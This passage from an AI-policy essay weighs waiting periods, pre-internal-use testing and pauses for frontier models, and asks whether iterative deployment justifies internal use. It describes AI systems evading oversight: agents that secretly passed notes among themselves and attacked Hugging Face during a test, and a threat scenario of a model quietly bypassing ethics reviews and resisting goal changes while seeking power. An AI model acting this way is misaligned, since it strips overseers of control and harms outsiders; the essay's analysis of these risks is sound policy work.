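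Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a rough calculation that leaves out this effect. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that Anthropic could lose control after six more generations of Claude and that progress would stop completely during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He called the assumption that progress would stop optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's result of 37 days, less than half as long, suggests he was right.

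Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates, which are for two earlier milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They agree well with Gould and Bostock's figures, but both sets come from the same group's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

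The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The estimates also assume that AI will speed up its own development until it reaches superintelligence. Someone who doubts that would also doubt the figures, and might see less need for a wait.

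In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei hoped that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock's estimate is 126 days, about a third of a year. The wait could still be worthwhile because of what people do during it, which the estimate does not measure. For example, two months of testing that uncovered a serious fault would be valuable even if superintelligence arrived on the same date.

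Patel's rule would probably give somewhat more time than a 90-day wait after training, because its waiting period starts later. But research would continue on older models, and Brinton acknowledges that a release-first rule would not slow progress enough on its own. The main advantage of Patel's rule over Amodei's is that people would learn from using the model.

### Assessment before internal use

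Another approach is to test a model before staff start using it, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that most company safety policies concentrate on testing before release. METR argues that this is inadequate for AI, because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers, though it makes sense for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research likewise wants evaluators to test models during training.

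Häggström and Patel do not address the details of such testing, but *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a scheme. While training a model, a company would regularly save a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current weights) and send an independent auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of those exact weights). For a fixed number of days afterward, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.

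The company could keep training the model during the wait. If the wait blocked training too, annawang argues, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. They could also keep improving their methods and then make a sudden jump in capability when the wait ended.

The scheme would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a series of minor improvements would eventually trigger a new wait. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of a single checkpoint, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

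Testing a model before internal use addresses the subset problem better than releasing it first. The tests can focus on whether the model deceives its monitors or sabotages research, and leave out whether a stranger could jailbreak it. Testing also doesn't give rivals access to the model.

The weakness of relying on assessment is that nobody knows how to do the most important tests well. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on them. A company could complete 90 days of assessment and still have little idea how its model would behave when doing research. Public use is also a poor test of whether a model would sabotage research, but it exposes the model to many more people and to situations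 its testers would not have thought of.

### The case for a pause

Some critics think all these measures are far too small. Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

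Häggström would go further and have Anthropic stop even if nobody else did. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

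Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the US alone paused for several years, it would lose that lead. Even a 60- to 90-day waiting period, which is estimated to cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months by the later milestone, could use up much of a six-month lead.

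Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a related objection to stopping unilaterally. He argues that careful companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive safety measures. If they stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and might take greater risks. Mechanize, a company in the AI industry, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so he has less reason than Christiano to accept the drawbacks of stopping.

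The disagreement is mainly about whether careful engineering can make the risk small enough in the time available. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei asserts that it can without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he does not expect Anthropic's standards to be adequate for superintelligence. If he is right, 90 days of public use might reveal the danger but would not leave enough time to fix it.

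A person can support both a pause and a release-first rule. Lifland thinks waiting periods are promising but should be longer. AdamYedidia would prefer to stop frontier progress altogether but considers Patel's amendment a big improvement on Amodei's plan.

### What people would learn, and before which decision

The options differ in who gets to study a model and in how late the study comes.

| Option | What society would learn | Before which decision |
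|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only what the company or its evaluators publish after two weeks | Using the model for capabilities research |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | The same, with more time for testing, plus lessons from public use if the company releases the model | Using the model for capabilities research |
| Testing before internal use | Results the company or auditor publishes | Any internal use beyond safety testing |
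| Brinton's rule | How a released version behaves, with no minimum period of use | Using the model for internal research |
| Patel's rule | How a released version behaves over at least 90 days | Using the model to build its successor |
| A pause in AI R&D | More about existing models, but little about unreleased ones unless companies disclose or release them | Resuming work on more capable models |

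Under Patel's rule, the public would learn the most about a new model before the company could use it to build the next one. Testing before internal use would happen earlier and protect against a model that is dangerous from the first day staff have it. The two could be combined. Evaluators would check the model for misalignment, and the company would then release it and wait the 90 days. An exception could cover a model that is dangerous only because the public might misuse it, if outside evaluators confirmed this and the company waited at least as long before using it for research.

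Both come too late for some dangers. Lifland points out that a model too risky to use anywhere may be too risky to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. Only a pause, or an assessment before training like the one Amodei proposes, would come before the decision to train.

Public use also cannot by itself stop a company from using a model for research. If users discovered on day 60 that a model was deceiving them, Patel's rule would still let the company start using it for research on day 91 unless a regulator intervened. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block internal use, and an agency could extend the wait. Patel's amendment would give that agency evidence from the public as well as from the company.

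## Whether the societal-experiment justification survives

OpenAI's defence of gradual release treats society as the place where people find out what AI does, which makes each release a kind of experiment. Sociologists and philosophers have long asked when such experiments are acceptable. Their answers apply both to the models companies release and to those they keep for their own staff.

### Society as a laboratory

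A societal experiment introduces a technology whose effects people can fully learn only by using it in society. *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994), an early sociological account of the idea, begins with the unusual freedom scientists have in the laboratory to be wrong without answering for the social consequences. That freedom depends on their work having practically no effect outside the laboratory, either because they can reverse or interrupt it or because its effects are negligible.

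Some questions cannot be answered under those conditions. The main American study of reactor safety, from 1974, did not consider burning cable insulation as a possible cause of a major accident. In 1975 a candle started a serious fire at Browns Ferry, a working nuclear plant, exposing the public to risk. The accident led engineers to run simulations that allowed for candles, and they found unexpected faults in almost every American reactor.

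Language models raise the same difficulty. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, explains that benchmarks may cover only the abilities researchers already know about, and that no test of a model can measure a social effect such as the automation of jobs. Mollen also notes that some critics think the comparison with experiments is irrelevant, while others complain that scholars use the word "experiment" too broadly for it to explain anything. Those objections are weaker in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI itself defends release by pointing to what people will learn. Anyone who exposes others to a risk for the sake of learning should expect questions about how the learning works.

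### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) proposes sixteen conditions for technologies whose risks may be unknown. He adapted them from codes for medical research, such as the Nuremberg Code.

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know its social effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and make corrections, rather than try harder to predict the effects. He traces this approach to thinkers such as Karl Popper, who favoured piecemeal reform over revolution. The approach is very close to OpenAI's principle.

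Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that this can work for technology. Developers often cannot identify everyone their product will affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto a technology that benefits everybody else. When the risks are unknown, nobody can give people the information they need to decide. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and adds protections so that a majority cannot exploit a minority.

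Eight of his conditions matter most for AI models:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No better way to learn | Developers first exhaust other reasonable means, such as laboratory and field tests |
| Monitoring | Someone watches for harm and respects people's privacy |
| Containment | The people in charge limit the risks as far as they reasonably can |
| Gradual scaling up | The experiment grows in deliberate steps, to avoid large-scale harm and improve learning |
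| Ability to stop | The people in charge are able and willing to change or end the experiment |
| Informed subjects | The people exposed to the experiment know about it |
| Legitimate approval | A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment |
| A say for those affected | Subjects can influence how the experiment starts, runs and ends |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, so an experiment can fail to meet one and still be acceptable.

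OpenAI's five premises cover learning, step size, stakes and the power to correct mistakes, but none is about informing people or getting approval. In the same 2023 statement, however, OpenAI called for "public consultation for major decisions." Van de Poel has no condition like premise 2, that the released model should be close to the strongest one in use. He had little reason to include one, because his examples include Google Glass and driverless cars, which do little to society while they stay inside the company.

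### Public release while a stronger model is in use

Public release does well on learning and monitoring because users find failures that testers miss, and anyone can publish what they find. Earlier internal use can even help a company meet the first condition, since a few weeks of staff trials are a kind of field test.

A company can usually switch off a public model, but repairing one is harder. Mollen points out that engineers can redesign a car or a toaster to fix a specific fault, but can't change a large language model as easily. The company therefore has to apply many of the lessons from one model to its successor. If it has already built the successor, those lessons can come too late, even though it can still switch off the old model.

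A stronger internal model also makes it harder to scale up gradually. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that if progress speeds up and releases do not become more frequent, AI will improve fairly smoothly inside the companies and in jumps outside them.

The public is also less well informed than it appears, because people who know about Claude and ChatGPT may not know how far these products trail the models inside the companies. A head teacher could spend a week testing the current Claude before writing a five-year homework policy and still not know what the company's more capable internal models can do.

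The societal experiment had weak approval to begin with. Linnet Taylor's essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls generative AI an experiment "that is being conducted upon us". Taylor objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the experiment's subjects. The closest thing to official approval in 2026 was the US government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6. But that was an improvised response to security concerns, and nobody asked whether the public accepted the experiment.

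Customers have a say because they can complain or switch to a rival. People whose employer or local authority has adopted an AI system have less choice, and Mollen doubts they can meaningfully opt out.

### Internal use as a second experiment

By Krohn and Weyer's standard, internal use is exempt from all this as laboratory work only if its effects stay inside the company's laboratory. They did not when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Even if nothing escapes, the main product of AI research is a new model, which the company usually hopes to release. A fault that one model introduces into its successor can then reach everyone who uses the successor.

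Krohn and Weyer also require an experiment to have hypotheses, arrangements for observing its effects and an organised research process. Without organised research, they prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". Internal use meets this standard unevenly. Anthropic writes down its expectations in risk reports and monitors its models, but OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another for months without the company noticing.

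Staff are the most obvious subjects of the second experiment. Although their income may make them reluctant to object, they know which model they are using, the company pays them, and they can resign.

Outsiders bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. In January 2025 METR listed three ways a model could harm the public before its release. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend. METR added that companies developing models in secret impose these risks "without the public's knowledge or consent". It noted that society already requires strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results.

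The public has since learned some things from Anthropic's disclosure that it keeps models for internal use and from newspaper coverage of those models. But consent is still missing. Hugging Face found out about OpenAI's test by being attacked, and had never agreed to take part.

Critics can object that no public body has approved the experiment on people's behalf. This is a better objection than demanding everyone's permission, because van de Poel's argument against individual vetoes applies here too. A defender could answer that lawmakers in California and New York knew about internal use when they passed their laws, and chose to require reports instead of banning it. But officials who can only receive reports cannot refuse approval. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that the rules on quarterly summaries do not specify what companies should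 disclose about internal use.

### Loss of control and concentrated power

Stix and colleagues describe two hypothetical threat scenarios in detail. Both begin with a company that uses its best model to automate AI research.

In one scenario, the company loses control of the model. It gives the model the broad task of improving AI research. The model soon cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so the developers trust it with bigger projects and more resources. The model then runs into obstacles, such as lengthy ethics reviews and people who try to change its goal. Whenever it quietly gets around an obstacle, its work goes better, which reinforces the habit. Eventually it seeks power for its own sake while still appearing cooperative. By the time anyone notices, it may have influenced its successors and spread through the company's systems.

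In the other scenario, control stays with very few people, an executive and several trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to a model far better than anything outside the company. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but an AI could do much of their work. Outsiders might get no warning, because progress from better software does not require a visible new data centre. Power can also become this concentrated without a plot, if governments gradually grow dependent on the company's AI for important decisions.

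The pace in these scenarios no longer seems far-fetched. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues supposed that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and nine times as efficient with AI doing research. Since nine is three squared, a year of progress would take six months. METR's estimate for Anthropic eighteen months later was also about a doubling of the pace, though the two figures measure different things.

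Other parts of the scenarios have less support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated and tried to hide it, but models still need people for the most important parts of training. There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI company has tried to seize political power. Employees' willingness to talk to reporters would make such a plan harder to keep secret.

A milder concentration of power already exists. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, who objected in June that Anthropic was using its own top model for frontier AI research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement to everyone than slow it down. But he argues that if a company has the best model and calls for a slowdown, it should prevent its own staff from using that model for frontier AI research.

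### How well internal use meets the conditions

In some respects, internal use meets van de Poel's conditions better than public release does. Few people are involved, the company can record everything the model does, and it can switch the model off without upsetting customers. Giving a model first to staff, then to selected partners and finally to the public also looks like the gradual scaling up he recommends, so the case is convincing for harms to users.

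For other harms, the number of users is a poor measure of scale. Ten researchers who let a model run training experiments unsupervised may create more risk than ten thousand people who ask it for recipes. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, apply the sixteen conditions to AI in schools in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025). They recommend step-by-step testing for software that assists a teacher, but would require it once teachers sometimes hand oversight to the software. By the same logic, a model that helps design its successor should face stricter trials than a chatbot. Yet one company that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.

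Stopping an experiment can also be difficult. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) notes that traditional experiments assume an experimenter who can control the system from outside, and that this assumption fails when society adopts a new technology. AI companies have a similar problem with their own models. Staff use AI to write code, analyse results and check other AI systems' work, so the tools they need to detect a fault may share it. Stix and colleagues argue that companies also have less incentive to invest in safeguards for internal models, because good safeguards on a public product improve its reputation and make it more useful to customers.

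Outsiders have almost no say in how companies use their most capable models before release. Better information would help. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that detailed reports on how far companies have automated AI research could give the public early warning of faster progress. But the public would still need some way to influence the experiment.

### Two companies with identical releases

Suppose two companies, Early Labs and Later Labs, release identical models on the same dates, each three months after finishing it, so customers see no difference between the companies. Early Labs lets its researchers use every model as soon as it is ready. Later Labs runs safety tests but does not use a model for research until release day, and it employs more people to make up for the lost help.

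Customers also learn the same things from both companies' models, but Early Labs has three months of experience with each model in real work and may know about faults that Later Labs has missed. Society benefits if Early Labs shares this knowledge. If it doesn't, outsiders depend on a company that has learned more than they have and chooses what to tell them. Mollen raises a similar concern about AI research moving into private companies, which can then decide which questions to study.

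The risk of theft is similar at both companies. METR points out that a trained model is worth stealing whether or not anyone is using it, so Later Labs also has to protect its models during the wait. The other risks differ more, because at Early Labs a model that nobody outside the company has examined spends three months working on its successor, while a small group has sole use of its abilities.

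Now suppose that a month after release, users discover that the model hides its mistakes from people who check its work. Both companies can withdraw it. Later Labs has used it for research for one month and can redo that work. Early Labs has used it for four months and may have finished a successor with its help. Early Labs has to find out which code and data the model worked on, and perhaps discard the successor.

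Even if the releases really are identical and Early Labs has done no harm so far, its internal use may still have endangered people, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has endangered others. Both companies have the same record of safe public releases, so that record cannot show that Early Labs' internal use is safe. If only the size and timing of public steps mattered, the two companies would be equally justified.

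The example leaves out speed, the main attraction of internal use. In practice, Early Labs would probably pull ahead, and Later Labs would feel pressure to copy it.

### Sixty days to build, ninety days to release

A hypothetical company finishes its first model on January 1, 2027. It uses each model to build the next in 60 days, and releases each model 90 days after finishing it.

| Model | Finished and in internal use | Public release | Newest internal model on release day |
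|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 1 | April 1 | Model 2 |
| 2 | March 2 | May 31 | Model 3 |
| 3 | May 1 | July 30 | Model 4 |

When the public first uses Model 1 on April 1, Model 2 has been ready for 30 days and the company is halfway through building Model 3. If people take 45 days to discover a serious fault in Model 1, they find it on May 16. By then the company has finished Model 3 and is using it to build Model 4.

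The lesson arrives before the successor is finished only if:

release delay + time to learn < time to build the next model

Here the left side is 90 + 45 = 135 days, and the right side is 60. If building a model took 180 days, the same release policy would leave 45 days to spare. A company can therefore lose the chance to learn in time because its research speeds up, without becoming more secretive. The real deadline is earlier, since a lesson learned the day before a model is finished can hardly affect its design.

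However, Model 2's public release is still 15 days away on May 16, so the company has time to add safeguards, retrain the model or cancel the release.

The figures are invented but not extreme. Anthropic has recently released models about ten weeks apart, and the public has typically gotten each one about ten weeks after internal use began, so the first reports from users would have reached the company at about the time its next model was ready.

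### Society adapts to what it uses

A defender of iterative deployment can accept this timetable and still think the justification survives. Most of what society has to adapt to comes from models that people can use. An unreleased model does not write students' essays, help strangers run scams or answer calls for a bank. Schools, police and employers are mainly affected by how much more capable each public release is than the last, and the company can still apply what it learns from one release before the next.

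One defence of internal use is that it makes the experiment safer, because staff can find faults before the public encounters them and the company can judge a release better if it has already seen what the next model can do. Companies do sometimes hold a model back at a late stage, as OpenAI did in September. Van de Poel's framework is also compatible with this defence, because an experiment that does poorly on one condition can still be acceptable.

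This is a strong argument for releasing products gradually. Its first problem is that public releases are gradual only if companies keep each step small. People who had been using Claude Opus got most of the jump to Mythos at once when Fable arrived.

A more serious difficulty is that a model can affect people who have never used it. Hugging Face had to respond to an attack by models it could not examine. Mathematicians have had to absorb hundreds of results from an OpenAI model they cannot use. If a company's internal models speed up its research, everyone else has less time to prepare for the results. People outside also have weaker tools for responding. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the benefits society loses when the public model lags behind include AI that helps people reason and coordinate, and AI that helps outside safety researchers.

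### Lessons that arrive too late

The harshest view is that the justification has failed altogether. The risk was worth taking because people could use what they learned to decide what came next. On the 60-day timetable, the company has used Model 1 to build Model 2 before anyone outside has tried Model 1, so the public learns the consequences of that decision only after the company has made it.

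This brings back Collingridge's dilemma. Gradual release was supposed to let people learn about the technology while they could still change it. If each model shapes its successor before outsiders see it, the technology becomes entrenched before they can learn about it. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in 2023, when it wrote that AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly". Gradual release works badly under those conditions because it relies on time between steps.

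It is not enough for lessons from Model 1 to reach Model 4. Suppose developers learn that Model 1 hides sabotage. By then, Models 2 and 3 may have inherited the problem, and Model 3 is helping to build Model 4.

The argument holds for faults that models can pass on to later models, but many lessons remain useful after a delay. If users find that Model 1 gives poor medical advice in Swahili, a correction in Model 4 is late but still worth having. For now, people also do enough of the important research to limit how far one model can shape the next.

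Companies can also change the timetable. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next models, so what users learn from Fable 5.2 can still influence that training, though it comes too late for the stronger model the company already has. Premise 5 therefore holds for some decisions but not for others.

### A justification for public use only

The justification may survive only for risks that arise from public use. Fraud, cheating, bad advice and disruption at work depend on what people do with released models. Public use reveals these problems, and companies can respond before the next release. But customers see little of the risk that a model will sabotage its successor, that an employee will misuse a model, or that someone will steal an unreleased one, and releasing models in small steps does not make internal use more gradual.

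This verdict fits the evidence best, but the division between internal and public risks is not absolute. A fault that begins in internal research can later reach the public in a released model. Public use can also provide evidence about internal risks. METR drew on such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, but that evidence did not cover Mythos Preview, which only staff could use.

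Some risks of public use also fall outside the justification. It covers harms that appear soon enough for companies to respond and are limited enough for society to recover. If a released model helped someone make a pathogen, what society learned would be a poor defence of the release.

Companies therefore need a separate justification for internal use. They may be able to argue that internal use helps them find security flaws and do safety research, which would meet van de Poel's requirement that an experiment have a reasonable prospect of social benefit. They would still have to show that they can contain the risks and stop in time, and a public body would have to approve the experiment on behalf of everyone outside the company. Amodei's proposed law would be a step toward such approval because it would let the government block a model's internal use.
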